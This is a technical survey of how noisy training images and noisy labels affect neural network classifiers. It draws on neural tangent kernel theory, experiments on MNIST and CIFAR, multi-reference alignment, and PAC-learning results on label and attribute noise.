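Accuracy varied most between noisy versions of the training set at intermediate values of p, not at pure noise. If a network gets a given test image right with probability m, the variance of that result is m(1 − m), which is 0.09 when the network guesses at random among ten classes and 0.25 when it is right half the time.

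### Matching training noise to test noise

In a second experiment on MNIST, the researchers damaged the test images too, setting p separately for training and testing. For each level of test damage, the best training level was close to the test level. A network should therefore train on digits like those it will classify, whether they are clean or have half their pixels replaced. The linear model in the previous section may explain this, since its best weights depend on how much noise obscures each feature, so weights learned at one noise level are wrong for another.

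The reverse comparison gave a different result. Whatever the training damage, a network always did best on clean test images.

If the amount of damage in the test images is unknown, one compromise is the training level with the highest accuracy averaged over all test levels from 0 to 1, which was about p = 0.65. But this average gives pure noise, on which no network can beat guessing, the same weight as clean images. Someone who expects mostly light damage should probably train at a lower level.

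Convolutional networks trained on photographs provide similar evidence. Akbiyik trained 25 networks on noisy versions of each of two small sets of ImageNet photographs, and accuracy was high where the training and test noise matched. *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (2016), a study of closely related categories such as bird species, also recommends equal noise levels in training and testing. However, it advises against adding artificial noise to achieve this, because doing so greatly reduced accuracy on clean images and helped only when the test noise was strong.

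Mixing clean and noisy training images avoids much of this conflict. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found that a small share of noisy images gives most of the benefit, and that accuracy on clean images started to fall when a larger share had strong Gaussian noise. The same approach worked for blur, which mixes neighbouring pixels instead of changing each one independently. Under the strongest blur, accuracy rose from about 20% to more than 80% when 10 to 20% of the training images were blurred.

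### How the network comes to compare class averages

Tahmassebpur and colleagues explain the high accuracy with a theory of extremely wide networks trained on squared error. The theory uses the neural tangent kernel, a number that measures how much training on one image affects the network's output for another. To compute it, one takes the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight for each image, multiplies the matching derivatives, and adds the products. In such wide networks, the kernel hardly changes during training, so one can calculate the trained network's output without training it, as a weighted sum of the training labels whose coefficients depend on the kernel.

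The kernel of a fully connected network depends on the images only through their overlaps. The overlap of two images is the average, over all pixels, of the product of their values. The researchers first shift and scale each clean image so that its pixel values have mean 0 and variance 1, which gives every image an overlap of 1 with itself. The noise has the same mean and variance.

At p = 1, the training images are pure noise. Any two of them have an average overlap of 0, and only by chance does one resemble the test image more than another. Swapping two training images would leave all these averages unchanged, so the images provide no basis for predicting one class over another.

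When p is just below 1, a small fraction 1 − p of the signal survives. The average overlap between a clean test image and a noisy training image is 1 − p times what it would be if both were clean. For two training images, the factor is (1 − p)², because both are noisy. At p = 0.97, these factors are 0.03 and 0.0009. To a first approximation, the training images are still interchangeable except in how much they resemble the test image.

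Each training image therefore raises the score of its own class in proportion to its overlap with the test image. Suppose there are N training images, divided equally among C classes. Adding up the contributions of one class gives N/C times the test image's overlap with the average image of that class. The score of class i is approximately

constant + B(1 − p)(N/C) × (1/d) Σ_k x_k(m_ik − m_k) + A√(N/(Cd)) × ξ_i.

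Here x is the test image, m_i is the average of the clean training images in class i, and m is the average of all clean training images. The random number ξ_i has mean 0 and variance 1 and represents the noise that didn't cancel. A and B depend on the network's depth, the type of unit and the noise distribution, but are the same for every class.

Apart from the random term, the network picks the class whose average image has the largest overlap with the test image. The overlap with m is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the choice. Strictly, this is the nearest-class-average rule only if all the class averages have the same length, because otherwise the largest overlap may not mean the smallest distance. The network is never trained on a clean image, but the noise largely cancels over many images with the same label, so the clean averages determine the rule. A wrong label, by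 contrast, would add an image to the wrong average.

If the images and the noise are normalised as described, the theory guarantees that B isn't negative. Without this normalisation, B could be negative for some networks, and those networks would favour the class that the test image resembles least.

### What halving the signal costs

A signal too weak to see in one image can become reliable when averaged over many. Suppose a test image of a 7 has an average overlap of 0.5 with clean 7s and 0.3 with clean 1s. At p = 0.97, these shrink to 0.015 and 0.009, a difference of 0.006. The noise in a single overlap has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.036 for 784 pixels, which is six times the difference. Averaging over 400 training images per class divides this noise by 20. The difference between the two averages is then about 2.4 times its standard deviation, so the test image has a higher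 average overlap with the 7s than with the 1s with 99% probability.

In general, the signal grows in proportion to (1 − p)N/C and the noise in proportion to √(N/(Cd)). Dividing one by the other and squaring gives the signal-to-noise ratio, which is proportional to

(1 − p)² dN/C.

Halving the surviving signal cuts the ratio to a quarter, so the network needs four times as many training images per class to compensate. In the example, raising p from 0.97 to 0.985 lowers the probability that the 7 beats the 1 from 99% to 88%, and using 1,600 images per class would restore it to 99%. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the surviving signal to a tenth and requires 100 times as many images.

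More pixels also help. The researchers tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to as much as 64 × 64 pixels with bilinear interpolation. Enlarging adds no detail, but each pixel gets its own noise, so neighbouring pixels give several independent readings of nearly the same brightness. A camera with more pixels may not have this advantage, since smaller pixels collect less light and are usually noisier.

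The researchers varied N from 1,000 to 4,000 and d from 784 to 4,096 at p = 0.97. They measured each test image's signal-to-noise ratio by comparing the average score of the correct class with how much that score varied across 20 noisy training sets. If the ratio is proportional to Nd, plotting its logarithm against the logarithm of Nd should give a line with slope 1. They fitted a line to this plot. They also found that accuracy on clean images rose with both N and d, as the formula predicts. Because p was fixed, these experiments don't test the factor (1 − p)².

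### Where the theory fits and where it fails

To compare the theory with real networks, Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 2,048 units on 4,000 normalised images. At p = 0.97, they averaged the outputs of 5,000 networks, 50 for each of 100 noisy training sets. After they fitted B and the constant, the formula matched the average outputs almost exactly on all three image sets. This is strong evidence for the rule, because they fitted only two numbers for 10,000 test images with ten scores each. But averaging removes the random term, so a single network would fit the formula much less closely.

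The formula also reproduced the fall in accuracy between p = 0.9 and p = 1, which does depend on the factor 1 − p. For this comparison, the researchers took the size of the random term from the networks' outputs instead of predicting it, so the accuracy curves test the form of the theory more than its ability to predict accuracy in advance.

The networks were more accurate than the formula predicted when p was below about 0.9, and the gap grew as the noise weakened. They can evidently learn more than class averages when more of each image is left. The nearest-class-average rule therefore only partly explains the accuracies of 70% and higher at p = 0.8.

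An appendix repeats the tests with additive Gaussian noise, using the mixture (1 − p)x + pξ. At p = 0.97, the noise is 32 times as strong as the image. The formula again matched the average outputs and the accuracy curves, with visible departures below about p = 0.9. Replacement noise leaves some pixels intact, but additive noise damages all of them, so the formula's fit can't depend on a few intact pixels.

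Four smooth types of unit gave similar accuracy at every noise level, although two of them, tanh and Swish, had a modest advantage under the heaviest noise. For deeper networks, whose units replace negative values with 0, the formula still described the average outputs but matched the accuracy curves only roughly.

### Photographs and convolutional networks

All these experiments used small greyscale images (784 pixels) with one centred object, fully connected networks, and independent noise in each pixel. Nothing in this set-up depends on which pixels are neighbours, so a fully connected network would learn equally well, apart from chance differences, if the pixels of every image were rearranged in the same random order. The results may therefore not apply to networks that use the layout of a picture.

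The theory also doesn't promise high accuracy for every collection of images, because the rule works only if the class averages differ enough, as Tahmassebpur and colleagues point out. The average of many centred 7s still looks like a blurry 7. Photographs of cats show the animal in different places, sizes and poses, so their average probably keeps much less of its shape. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Object Recognition in Images* (2019) has a plot where MNIST's classes are easier to separate than CIFAR-10's, but the plot shows only the two directions in which the images vary most.

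The experiments on photographs used lighter noise. The strongest Gaussian noise in the study by Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues had σ = 0.5, about twice the standard deviation of CIFAR-10's pixel values. That corresponds to p = 0.67 at most, well below the range where the nearest-class-average rule fits. Their impulse noise replaced at most a fifth of the pixels in the main experiments. These results support matching the training noise to the test noise, but they don't show whether a convolutional network would also classify by class averages at p = 0.97.

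### Why random warps are different

Tahmassebpur and colleagues didn't test warps, so what follows is an inference from their theory and from related work in signal processing. Averaging many images cancels independent noise and leaves a fainter copy of the clean class average. A warp moves many pixels together, and averaging warped images produces a blur that more data doesn't remove.

Suppose each image is a single row of eight pixels, where class A is 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 and class B is 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0. Each training image is shifted by a random number of pixels, wrapping around at the ends, with all eight shifts equally likely. Every pixel then has an average of 0.25 in both classes, so the nearest-class-average rule can do no better than guessing. A rule that checks whether the two bright pixels are adjacent would still always be right.

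Even small shifts can make the rule fail. If the training images shift by at most one pixel either way, the average for A is 0, 0.33, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33, 0, 0, 0 and the average for B is 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33, 0, 0. Multiplying the unshifted B by each average and summing the products gives 1 for A and 0.67 for B, so the rule picks the wrong class. This example depends on detail only one pixel wide. A one-pixel shift would blur the broader strokes of a handwritten digit much less, so the rule might still work there.

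The same reasoning raises a doubt about convolutional networks. A network that gives the same answer for every shift of an image can use only the total brightness of a class average, which the normalisation sets to zero. In such a network, the first useful signal would come from pairs of pixels and would shrink as (1 − p)² instead of 1 − p. Real convolutional networks are only partly insensitive to shifts, so they may fall in between.

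Multi-reference alignment is a problem in signal processing that combines shifts with noise. The task is to recover one unknown signal from many noisy copies, each shifted by an unknown amount. It isn't classification, but it shows how much harder averaging becomes when the copies don't line up. According to *The sample complexity of multi-reference alignment* (2017), the number of copies needed under heavy noise grows as 1/SNR³ if all shifts are equally likely, where SNR is the signal's energy divided by the noise variance. Without shifts, it grows only as 1/SNR. Abbe, Bendory and colleagues (2017), in *Multireference Alignment is Easier with an Aperiodic Translation Distribution*, find a rate of 1/SNR² if some shifts are more likely than others and their probabilities don't follow a repeating pattern. Halving the signal's strength divides the SNR by four, which gives these costs:

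| Unknown shifts | Copies needed grow as | Cost of halving the signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/SNR | 4 times as many |
| Uneven, with no repeating pattern | 1/SNR² | 16 times as many |
| All equally likely | 1/SNR³ | 64 times as many |

A rough calculation explains these rates. If all shifts are equally likely, a plain average gives only the total brightness, as in the example. Averages of products of two pixels give more, but they are the same for 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 and its mirror image, so we need products of three. Under heavy noise, a product of three pixels has a standard deviation of about σ³. Averaging n copies divides this by √n, so n has to grow as σ⁶, or 1/SNR³. *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025) gives the same limit and refers to an algorithm that attains it.

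Unknown shifts add far fewer copies to the number needed when the noise is light enough that the copies can be lined up before averaging. *Multi-Reference Alignment in High Dimensions* (Romanov, Bendory and Ordentlich, 2020) finds a sharp threshold for signals with a very large number of values L. When L/(σ² log L) is above 2, unknown shifts barely increase the number of copies needed. At or below 2, that number grows much faster with the noise. For 784 values with variance 1, the threshold would be at about σ = 7.7, or p = 0.88 in the mixing formula. This is only a rough guide, because the result is for circular shifts of one very long signal, whereas a set of 7s contains many different shapes and a random warp may also rotate or stretch them.

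## Corrupted images and wrong labels compared at equal rates

Ketha and Ramaswamy's networks lost accuracy roughly in proportion to the share of wrong labels, while Tahmassebpur and colleagues' networks still recognised most digits after training on images with four fifths of their pixels replaced. These experiments used different networks, training times and measures of damage, so they don't show which kind of damage is worse. In *Benign interpolation of noise in deep learning*, Theunissen, Davel and Barnard (2020) trained one network design on both kinds of damage at the same rates.

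### One network, three kinds of damage

The networks were fully connected, with ten hidden layers of 512 units that replace negative values with 0. The researchers trained them on 55,000 images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or KMNIST. They damaged each training example with probability P in one of three ways.

For label noise, they replaced the label with one of the other nine, each equally likely, so P is the η of symmetric label noise. For Gaussian replacement, they kept the label but replaced the pixels with Gaussian random numbers that had the same mean and standard deviation as the originals. For structured replacement, they rotated the image by 90 degrees and inverted its brightness, so a 7 became a dark figure on its side against a bright background, still labelled 7.

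Gaussian replacement erases almost all information about the label, leaving only a faint clue in the average brightness, since a 1 has less ink than a 0. Structured replacement inverts and rotates the image, which loses no information because both steps can be reversed. Both change the image far more than additive noise at moderate σ, which leaves the picture visible.

Each network trained until it fitted every recorded label or reached 1,500 epochs, without early stopping, augmentation or any other explicit method to prevent overfitting. Of 297 networks, 293 reached zero training error, and the other four finished below 0.005%. The networks had therefore memorised their damaged examples, regardless of the type of damage.

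On clean test images, the error rate rose in direct proportion to the share of wrong labels. Under both kinds of image replacement, it hardly changed until too few true images were left. Theunissen and colleagues plot the error rates without tabulating them, so we know only approximately where accuracy drops. They expect it to drop earlier for harder tasks, smaller data sets and less flexible networks.

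At P = 0.9, image corruption leaves about 5,500 MNIST digits undamaged, which can teach a network a good deal. Rolnick and colleagues reached 90% accuracy with 2,000 reliable labels among ten times as many random ones, although they used a convolutional network. Label noise at P = 0.9 also leaves about 5,500 digits correctly labelled, but at that rate ten-class labels carry no information, so nothing in the data distinguishes the correct labels from the wrong ones.

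### What an ideal learner would do

The same difference appears in the class probabilities that a perfect learner would compute. Let f(x) be how common image x is among the clean images, and g(x) how common it is among the replacements. Let P_k be the probability of class k for a clean image x, and q_k the share of label k among replacements that look like x. In the damaged training set, an example that looks like x has label k with probability

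[(1 − P) f(x) P_k + P g(x) q_k] / [(1 − P) f(x) + P g(x)].

If no replacement looks like x, then g(x) = 0 and the result is P_k for any P. The corruption then only reduces the number of useful examples, as deleting a share P of the data would. Label noise, by contrast, changes the probability to (1 − λ)P_k + λ/K for every image, where λ is the share of labels redrawn.

Gaussian replacements practically never look like digits. A typical MNIST digit has about 600 black pixels, a mean brightness of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31. A Gaussian number with that mean and standard deviation falls within 0.05 of black about 12% of the time, so the chance that all 600 of those pixels do is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. An inverted digit has a bright background, so several hundred of its pixels differ in brightness by nearly 1 from those of any ordinary digit.

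Half-turned 6s and 9s act like wrong labels because for them g(x) is large exactly where the clean digits of the other class are.

### Separate units for separate images

An ideal learner separates clean and damaged images by definition, but a network trained by gradient descent has to use its weights to separate them. Theunissen and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with a single unit, which outputs a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, or 0 if the sum is negative. When the output is 0, a tiny change in the weights leaves it at 0, so the derivative of the loss with respect to those weights is zero. An image therefore changes a unit's incoming weights only if it activates the unit.

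The weighted sum equals ‖w‖‖a‖cos θ, where w is the vector of weights, a is the vector of incoming values and θ is the angle between them. If no constant is added to this sum, the unit is active for an image only if θ is less than 90 degrees.

Suppose a unit has weights for just two pixels, one in the stroke of a 7 and one in the background. Suppose also that these pixels have the values 1 and 0 in an ordinary 7, and 0 and 1 in a 7 that has been inverted and turned. A unit with weights 1 and −1 gets a sum of 1 from the ordinary 7 and −1 from the inverted one, so only ordinary 7s change its weights. A unit with weights −1 and 1 learns only from inverted 7s. A clean test image activates the first unit and leaves the second at 0, so what the second unit has learned can't affect the prediction.

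An image of a 7 mislabelled as a 1 still has pixel values of 1 and 0. It activates the same unit as a correctly labelled 7, so training on the false label changes weights that the classifier will use on clean test images.

This explanation also accounts for the similar results of Gaussian and structured replacement. If the network doesn't use the units that learned from replaced images when it classifies clean ones, it doesn't matter whether a replaced image still contains its class. Theunissen and colleagues compare structured replacement to training one network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST together. Class 6 would then include a handwritten 6, a shirt and a Japanese character, and the network could use different units for each.

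### Evidence from the units

To test the idea, the researchers recorded which training images activated each unit. For a given class, a unit's polarisation is

2 × |1/2 − share of damaged images among those that activate the unit|.

A unit's polarisation is 0 if half the images that activate it are clean and half are damaged, and 1 if they are all clean or all damaged. If 90 of the 100 pictures of a 7 that activate a unit are damaged, its polarisation is 0.8.

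Average polarisation across units and classes was high, especially with Gaussian replacement. It was lower in the early layers with label noise, as expected, because correctly and wrongly labelled 7s look alike and differ only in the required answer. It changed little from layer to layer with structured replacement.

High polarisation is weaker evidence that a unit separates clean images from the rest when P is far from one half. A unit that responds equally to every image has a polarisation of |1 − 2P|, so measured values are meaningful only relative to this baseline. At P = 0.1 the baseline is 0.8, because 90% of the images that activate the unit are clean. At P = 0.5 it is 0, so a high value does indicate separation.

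All these measurements come from training images, but the explanation is about clean test images. Clean test digits probably activate much the same units as clean training digits. However, a more direct test would be to switch off the units that respond mainly to damaged images and check whether accuracy on clean images stays the same.

The accuracy results can be explained without separate units. As Theunissen and colleagues point out, a network might memorise every example and classify a test image like the most similar training images. Replaced images would then be too different from the test images to affect the result, while mislabelled ones would be among the closest matches. Theunissen and colleagues prefer the explanation with separate units because of the polarisation measurements, so the problems with that measure affect the choice between the two explanations.

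### Error during training

Label noise and image replacement also produced different error curves over time. With label noise, the error on held-out images first fell to a low level, then rose as training continued. Near the point where the network fitted all its labels, the error fell slightly again, most visibly when more labels were right than wrong. This second fall, which researchers call epoch-wise double descent, didn't appear with either kind of image replacement.

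The researchers then trained networks for 50 epochs and kept the best version of each from that training. With label noise, the networks they kept had fitted nearly all the correctly labelled examples but only a small fraction of the mislabelled ones. This agrees with the two stages that Han and colleagues describe in training with wrong labels.

Theunissen and colleagues conjecture that error falls a second time because, once the network fits almost every training example, further training slightly improves the rule it applies to ordinary images. The held-out loss didn't fall a second time, so although the network got a few more images right, it must have become much more confident in some of its wrong answers.

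Error doesn't rise when Gaussian noise replaces some training images. These grids of random numbers have no shared pattern, so the network has to memorise them individually, as it does with wrong labels. Memorisation alone therefore doesn't explain the damage from label noise. It also matters whether the memorised examples resemble the images the network later has to classify.

### Convolutional networks and lighter noise

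This kind of separation is easy in fully connected networks trained on small greyscale images. A convolutional network applies each filter at every position, so clean and damaged images may share more of its early units. Still, the randomly labelled noise images that Rolnick and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 did no noticeable harm either.

For lighter noise, two ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10 allow an indirect comparison. When Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues added impulse noise to 10 to 20% of the training images, clean accuracy barely changed. When Ketha and Ramaswamy trained with 18% wrong labels, accuracy fell by 12.6 points. The size of the gap isn't reliable, because the training methods differed and Ketha and Ramaswamy's long training makes label noise more harmful.

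Separate units can't fully explain why light noise is harmless. A slightly grainy 7 has mostly the same bright and dark areas as a clean one, so it will activate many of the same units. Its influence on those units is mostly useful because its label matches what it shows. A correctly labeled image can therefore be harmless either because it still resembles its class or because it no longer resembles any clean image.

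### A rule for which both kinds of damage are alike

The large gap between label noise and image replacement also depends on the learner. Consider the nearest-class-average rule, to which heavily corrupted training images drive a network. Let m_i be the average clean image of class i and m the average of all K classes, which are equally common. With symmetric label noise, the images labelled i have the average

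(1 − η)m_i + η(Km − m_i)/(K − 1) = (1 − λ)m_i + λm.

Subtracting the overall average m leaves (1 − λ)(m_i − m).

If noise with average n replaces each pixel with probability p, the average of class i changes from m_i to (1 − p)m_i + pn, and the overall average changes from m to (1 − p)m + pn. Their difference is (1 − p)(m_i − m).

If λ = p, both kinds of damage shrink the difference between each class average and the overall average by the same proportion. With ten classes, replacing 80% of the pixels shrinks it as much as redrawing 80% of the labels, which makes 72% of them wrong. Suppose a pixel has an average brightness of 0.9 in 7s and 0.3 overall, a difference of 0.6. Redrawing half the labels lowers the 7s' average to 0.6 and leaves the overall average at 0.3. Replacing half the pixels with noise of average brightness 0.5 changes the averages to 0.7 and 0.4. The difference falls to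 0.3 in both cases.

The result is also the same if noise replaces a share p of whole images and leaves the rest untouched, because an average doesn't depend on which image each pixel came from. If Theunissen and colleagues had used the class-average rule in their experiment, label noise and Gaussian replacement would have weakened its signal almost equally. At P = 0.5, label noise would have multiplied the signal by 0.44 and replacement by 0.5, ignoring the small differences in brightness between classes.

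The table compares three learners on MNIST when half the labels are redrawn from all ten classes, which leaves 45% of the dataset mislabeled, and when Gaussian noise replaces half the images.

| Learner | Half the labels redrawn | Half the images replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class average | Differences from the overall average halve | Differences from the overall average halve |
| Label of the most similar training image | About 55% correct | About as accurate as with half the data |
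| Deep network trained until it fits every label | Error rises in proportion to the wrong labels | Error hardly changes |

Halving the differences between averages doesn't change their order, so with unlimited data the class-average rule would classify as well as before in both cases. With limited data, random errors in the averages matter more. These errors may differ between the two kinds of damage, because independent pixel noise is spread over all 784 directions, while mislabelled digits vary in the same directions as the test digits.

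### How much label noise learning theory allows

Experiments on other learners have also found label noise more harmful. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, report that Quinlan's decision trees suffered more from classification errors than from attribute noise. But their own theorem shows that a learner can tolerate a great deal of random label noise, and later theorems show that learners can tolerate much less of some kinds of attribute noise.

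These theorems use the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Each example is a list of attributes with a label of 0 or 1, and an unknown rule from a known class determines the label. Under the definition in Servedio's *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), an algorithm learns the class if, for every rule in the class and every distribution of examples, it has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a rule with error at most ε. In the noisy versions, the training examples contain noise, but the error is still measured on clean examples.

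Angluin and Laird assume that noise flips each label independently with probability η below one half. Suppose a candidate rule is wrong on a fraction d of clean examples. It disagrees with the recorded label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or if the rule is right and the label wrong. The disagreement rate is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

At η = 0.4, the true rule disagrees with 40% of the labels and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 42%. The gap is small, but the true rule always has the lowest expected disagreement rate, so enough examples will show which rule is true.

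Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, states the theorem with an explicit number of examples. Suppose the class contains N rules, including the true one, and η is at most some known bound η_b below one half. With at least

2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²)

examples, any rule with the fewest disagreements has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

A conjunction is a rule such as "x₁ is 1 and x₄ is 0". With ten attributes there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions, because each attribute must be 1, must be 0, or doesn't matter. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 8,200 examples at η_b = 0.2, 73,000 at 0.4 and 290,000 at 0.45. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Diochnos notes that later work found smaller ones.

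With two classes, λ = 2η, so label noise multiplies the difference between class averages by 1 − 2η. Halving this factor quadruples the required number of examples, as halving the surviving signal does in Tahmassebpur and colleagues' theory.

The theorem guarantees that the examples contain enough information to identify the best rule, but not that a program can find it quickly. Angluin and Laird show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements with the labels is intractable in general, although they give an efficient method for one important class of rules. A deep network trained until it fits every wrong label also minimizes disagreements, since it has none, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. The required number of examples grows with the logarithm of N, the number of possible rules. A network that can fit any labels on m two-class examples can represent at least 2ᵐ rules, so the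 formula requires more than m examples.

### When attribute noise hides the rule

How much attribute noise an algorithm can tolerate depends on whether all attributes are equally noisy. In *Can PAC learning algorithms tolerate random attribute noise?*, Goldman and Sloan (1995) studied noise that flips attributes at random and leaves the labels unchanged. If every attribute has the same flip rate, an algorithm can learn conjunctions at any rate below one half, even without knowing the rate. But if each attribute has its own unknown flip rate, no algorithm can tolerate rates above 2ε, however many examples it sees. A 1992 report on the same work calls this noise "nearly as harmful as malicious noise".

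An example with two attributes shows why. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 1 half the time and agree in 80% of clean examples. The label equals one of them, but the learner doesn't know which, and noise flips only the attribute that determines the label. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of correlated attributes of this kind.

| | The rule is x₁ | The rule is x₂ |
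|---|---|---|
| Noise | Flips x₁ in 20% of examples | Flips x₂ in 20% of examples |
| Recorded x₁ matches the label | 80%, because of the noise | 80%, because x₁ and x₂ agree that often |
| Recorded x₂ matches the label | 80%, because x₁ and x₂ agree that often | 80%, because of the noise |

In both columns, the recorded attributes are two copies of the label, each wrong independently in 20% of examples. The joint distribution of recorded attributes and labels is therefore the same in both, so a learner can't determine which column its data came from, even with unlimited data.

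The rules x₁ and x₂ disagree on 20% of clean examples, and any prediction on those examples is wrong for one of the rules. The learner's error if the correct rule is x₁ and its error if the correct rule is x₂ therefore add up to at least 20%, so one of them is at least 10%. If the attributes disagree with probability ρ, one error is at least ρ/2, which exceeds ε whenever ρ is above 2ε, the limit in the theorem.

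Label noise at the same 20% rate is easy to handle in this example. If the rule is x₁ and the attributes are clean, x₁ matches the recorded label 80% of the time and x₂ only 68%, so the learner can pick the better match. If noise instead flips both attributes at a 20% rate, the figures are the same, which is why equal rates are less harmful. If the rates are unequal but known, the learner can tell the attributes apart by checking which one is noisy.

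The ambiguity matters only if the rule must work on clean attributes. If the test examples have the same noise as the training examples, predicting the recorded x₁ is right 80% of the time in both columns, and no rule does better. Cheraghchi and colleagues also distinguish between finding the true rule and predicting accurately from noisy measurements.

Cheraghchi and colleagues also ask whether an algorithm could return a short list containing at least one accurate rule. Here the list would be x₁ and x₂. But with 20 such pairs, there are 2²⁰ ways to choose one attribute from each. They prove that for some types of rule, such as a majority vote among half of the attributes, the shortest such list grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

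An adversary who may replace whole examples is harder still to tolerate. For a target error of ε = 0.1, the limits are:

| Noise in the training data | Limit on the noise rate |
|---|---|
| Random label flips at one rate | Below 50% |
| Random attribute flips, equal rates, for conjunctions | Below 50% |
| Random attribute flips, unequal and unknown rates | No higher than 20% |
| Malicious replacement of examples | Below 9.1% |

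The last figure is ε/(1 + ε), from a theorem by Kearns and Li that Diochnos proves for this setting. The last two rows give limits that no algorithm can exceed, and learning may fail at lower rates.

### Attribute noise that turns into label noise

Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon (2001) prove in *Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability* that when every combination of attributes is equally common, attribute noise produces exactly the same data as a certain kind of label noise. This label noise keeps an example's attributes but records the label that the rule would give if they were randomly flipped. Random flips leave a uniform distribution unchanged, so this produces the same data as flipping the attributes and keeping the original label.

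Attribute noise with the same rate for every attribute can be equivalent to label noise whose rate depends on the example. Suppose the rule is "x₁ and x₂ are both 1", and noise flips each attribute with probability 0.1. The equivalent label noise mislabels 19% of the examples recorded as (1, 1), 9% of those recorded as (1, 0) or (0, 1), and 1% of those recorded as (0, 0).

Images are far from uniformly distributed over the possible grids of pixels, nearly all of which show nothing recognizable. Heavy corruption therefore usually moves an image away from the clean ones, and a learner can treat the corrupted image separately. Input corruption is exactly equivalent to label noise only in special cases, such as the 6s and 9s rotated by 180 degrees.

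Rules that depend on many attributes suffer most from attribute noise. A parity rule gives 1 if an odd number of its attributes are 1, so a single flip reverses the answer. With 20 relevant attributes and a flip rate of 10%, the correct rule matches the recorded label only 50.6% of the time, because an odd number of flips is almost as likely as an even number. With a 10% rate of label noise, it matches 90% of the time. Bshouty and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn parity rules from a practical number of examples under most distributions of attribute noise, even when the distribution is known. Data with noisy labels still contain enough information to learn parity rules, but according to Diochnos, finding an efficient method remains an open problem.

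The parity example also shows why "equal rates" needs a definition. If each of 20 attributes has a 10% chance of error, only 12% of examples are error-free, whereas a 10% rate of label errors leaves 90% correctly labeled. Theunissen and colleagues define the noise rate as the share of examples damaged, while in the theorems it is the rate of flips per attribute, so a 20% rate in one isn't equivalent to a 20% rate in the other.

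The theorems also have to cover the worst possible distribution of examples, whereas the evidence for a picture's class is usually spread over many pixels. But a photograph can resemble the two-attribute example. Suppose most cows in a training set stand on grass, and a smeared lens often hides the animal but leaves the edges of the picture clear. If the visible part of the animal then matches the label no more often than the grass does, it's impossible to tell from the photographs whether the label refers to the animal or the grass. More pictures from the same camera won't help, and a rule based on the animal will disagree with one based on the grass when a clear photograph shows a cow on a beach. Gaussian noise with the same σ in every pixel doesn't selectively hide the animal.
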